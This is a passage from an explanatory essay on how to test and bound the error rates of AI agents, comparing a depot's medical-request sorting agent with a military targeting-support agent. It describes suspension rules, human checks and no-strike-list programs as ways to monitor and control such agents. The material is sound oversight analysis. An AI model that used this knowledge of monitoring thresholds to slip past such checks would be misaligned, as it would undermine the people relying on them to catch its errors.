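These conditions weaken some claims much more than others. The depot's requirement that fewer than one urgent medical request in 1,000 go to a routine queue can still be tested in peacetime. At ten urgent requests a day, last year's archive contains 3,650, more than the 2,995 needed for 95% confidence if the agent makes no mistakes. A fresh copy of the agent could process them all in hours. Each supply officer checking the correct queues would need about 61 hours, at a minute per request.

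A targeting-support agent has become a more realistic prospect in the past few years. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. In June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support commanders, but promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. An agent in such a network might combine drone images, intercepted messages and older reports, then propose targets to an officer.

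| | Depot's sorting agent | Targeting-support agent |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | One urgent medical request | One proposed target, although a single false report can affect hundreds |
| Failure | Wrong queue | A proposal to attack something that isn't a lawful military target |
| Who can establish it | Two supply officers, from the form | Investigators, if they can reach the site and reconstruct what was known |
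| Chance to correct it | A clerk can move the request | None after the strike |
| Supply of trials | An archive of 3,650 a year | Exercises, and strikes with confirmed outcomes |
| What the enemy can influence | Demand, and any accounts it has taken over | What the sensors see and what the sources report |
| What a numerical limit could cover | The whole agent, for the recorded mix of requests | Particular checks around the agent |

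The depot could also enforce its limit during use by suspending the agent whenever two urgent requests go to the wrong queue in the same 30-day period. An agent that fails on exactly one request in 1,000 would trigger a suspension in about 4% of periods, while one that fails on one in 100 would trigger it in about 80%. The rule depends on clerks finding the misrouted requests, so they would have to search the routine queues every day. In the first week of a war, the depot could return to sorting by hand until it had checked the agent on the new mix of requests.

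For the targeting agent, the force could set an error limit for a conventional program that checks each proposal against a no-strike list, a database of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The requirement might allow the program to pass no more than one in 10,000 proposals that fall within a set distance of a listed site. Testers could generate 30,000 such proposals by computer, would know the right answer to each, and could rerun the test after every update. Other programs could reject coordinates outside the authorised area or intelligence older than a set number of hours.

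No such program can determine whether the list describes a building correctly. The Pentagon has been investigating a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Whatever caused that strike, a no-strike check protects a school beside a base only if someone has entered the school in the database with the correct location.
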